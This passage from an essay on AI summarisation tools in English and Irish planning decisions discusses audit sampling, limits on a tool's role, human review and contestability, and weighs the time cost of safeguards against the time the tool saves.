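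Random sampling is poor at finding a fault that affects only one kind of case. If the tool ignored photographs and this spoiled 20 of 1,000 drafts, a random sample of 32 would include at least one of the 20 slightly less than half the time. An auditor who suspected the problem could sample only letters with attachments, and would probably find it within a few files. Councils need both random and targeted samples, since a targeted sample finds only the faults that someone has thought of.

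An audit of 32 checks, at five minutes each, takes less than three hours. But in this example it would find only about three of the 90 faulty summaries, and the neighbour's would probably not be one of them. The audit helps her only if the council has decided in advance what it will do about a bad result. For instance, it could hold back decisions until officers had reread the letters in the affected batch, and stop using the summaries above a set fault rate. If the results come a year later, they can only help other people.

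### Limits on what the tool may do

Green would base a tool's role on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the tool has been shown to be trustworthy. When a decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone if the tool is untested. If it has passed rigorous, public tests, they should still do most of the work and use it only where research shows a benefit. Judging whether an extension does unacceptable harm to a neighbour needs a lot of discretion. By Green's standard, the government would have to show that officers decide better with PlanAssist's recommendation than without it, but the government's headline figure so far concerns time.

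Milton Keynes chose a narrower tool, which finds information and summarises comments while officers judge the proposal. Schramm draws a similar line for American environmental studies. She lists formatting and reviewed summaries of large datasets among the meaningful uses, and automated conclusions and drafts of full sections among the frivolous ones. The *DraftNEPABench* tests measured how well models draft sections, so the laboratories and some practitioners disagree about whether models should do this work at all.

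A ban on recommendations means the officer has no suggested answer to agree with, but it would not have protected the neighbour's objection, because the summary left out the window. A tool can still imply a recommendation by drafting a report in which the extension complies with every policy. Green cites simulated cases in which judges and law students gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score. Staff can also go outside the rules, as the use of ChatGPT at the Irish planning board showed.

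For small cases, the opposite limit might protect objectors better. The council could let the tool find policies and draft routine paragraphs, but switch off its summaries of comments whenever an application drew fewer than, say, 20 letters. Officers would then have only the original letters to work from. At a minute a letter, reading them would take at most about 20 minutes.

Green also wants an agency, before using a tool, to justify it in writing, publish evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and win approval through a public review. English councillors lost their vote on individual house extensions in October, but a council could still ask them whether its officers should use PlanAssist. They would currently have little evidence beyond the government's 58% figure, so the requirement to publish evidence first would be the most useful part of Green's proposal.

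### A fresh decision, and systems built to be contested

In Ireland, objectors can already seek a fresh decision by appealing to An Coimisiún Pleanála, while in England only applicants can appeal for one. A good review would follow the ICO's draft guidance on human intervention, under which the reviewer should see the original facts, consider any further evidence the person supplies, and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer would then look at a neighbour's photograph knowing that she thought somebody had missed it. She probably cannot claim such a review under data protection law, so a council would have to offer it voluntarily.

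An English council would have to offer a second officer's review before it issued the permission, because afterwards it can revoke the permission only by a formal order and may have to compensate the owners. A neighbour could ask for the review during the same five days she has to check the draft report. The second officer should reach a view without seeing the language model's recommendation or the first officer's, because otherwise the draft could influence both officers.

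The time needed for reassessments depends on how many people ask for one. If one application in 20 led to a request and each reassessment took four hours, the average would be 12 minutes per application. If chatbots added a request for review to every objection, the average could be far higher, and the council would need a filter, such as requiring the objector to name a fact that the report left out. Green's more general criticism is that rights that depend on a request place the burden on the affected person, who may not know about the right or have time to use it.

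Some scholars want designers to deal with this earlier. In 2019 the legal scholar Marco Almada argued that the European right to human intervention means little unless designers build systems in which people can intervene, an approach he called contestability by design. Kars Alfrink and colleagues developed the idea for public bodies in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023). They made a film about an imagined city vehicle that residents could dispute, and used it to interview 17 civil servants who worked with AI. They observe that most research on contestability concerns either individual appeals or public participation early in development, and that such work is probably not clearly connected to how developers later build the system.

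That missing connection matters in planning because people may never notice that separate complaints, like those of the 17 neighbours whose photographs the tool ignored, have a common cause. If a council logged every correction by type, and its contract obliged the supplier to investigate clusters, such complaints would lead to a repair. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) makes a related distinction between explanations, which help people understand a decision, and contestability, which lets them challenge it. A clear web page about PlanAssist would explain the tool but give the neighbour no better way to correct the draft.

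### Do the safeguards cancel the saving?

Delay harms people too. The owners may want the extension for a parent who can no longer manage the stairs. If 300 homes arrive a month late, the households waiting for them lose a combined 300 months, or 25 years. Supporters of PlanAssist can fairly object that, although each extra check is small, a long list of them could make officers' decisions as slow as they were before.

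Some invented but plausible figures show when that happens. Suppose an officer takes a minute to read a letter and another minute to compare it with its summary. A provisional view takes 15 minutes for the extension and two hours for the estate. One objector in ten corrects something, and each correction takes two minutes to handle.

| Extra officer time | Extension, 3 letters | Estate, 1,000 letters |
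|---|---|---|
| Read every letter | 3 minutes | 17 hours |
| Compare each with its summary | 3 minutes | 17 hours |
| Record a provisional view | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Handle objectors' corrections | Under 1 minute | 3 hours |
| Total | About 22 minutes | About 39 hours |

If assessing the extension took four hours unaided and PlanAssist saved 58% of that, it would save about two hours and 20 minutes. The four safeguards would take about a sixth of that time. Even if the tool saved only half as much, the officer would keep more than two-thirds of the smaller saving. PlanAssist currently handles only householder applications, and for those the claim that careful checking would make it pointless is weak.

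The claim is much stronger for the estate, where the full set would take more than a working week and cost more than the summaries saved. A council would need a cheaper combination there, such as a software check for omissions, highlighted originals for the flagged letters and an audit before the decision. This would miss more than a full reading would, and the council should tell objectors that it had accepted a less thorough check to save money.

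Extra staff hours also need not mean weeks of delay, since two officers could share the 39 hours while the council waited for the highway authority to reply. Urbanist Architecture notes that faster document review helps most where slow review is holding up an application. Evidence that checking AI summaries would slow the supply of homes is hard to find.

Applicants also lose time when an authority overlooks an objection. Aughinish Alumina reportedly lost its first permission this way. A second permission failed on other grounds, and almost four years after the first was granted, the company still had no valid permission.
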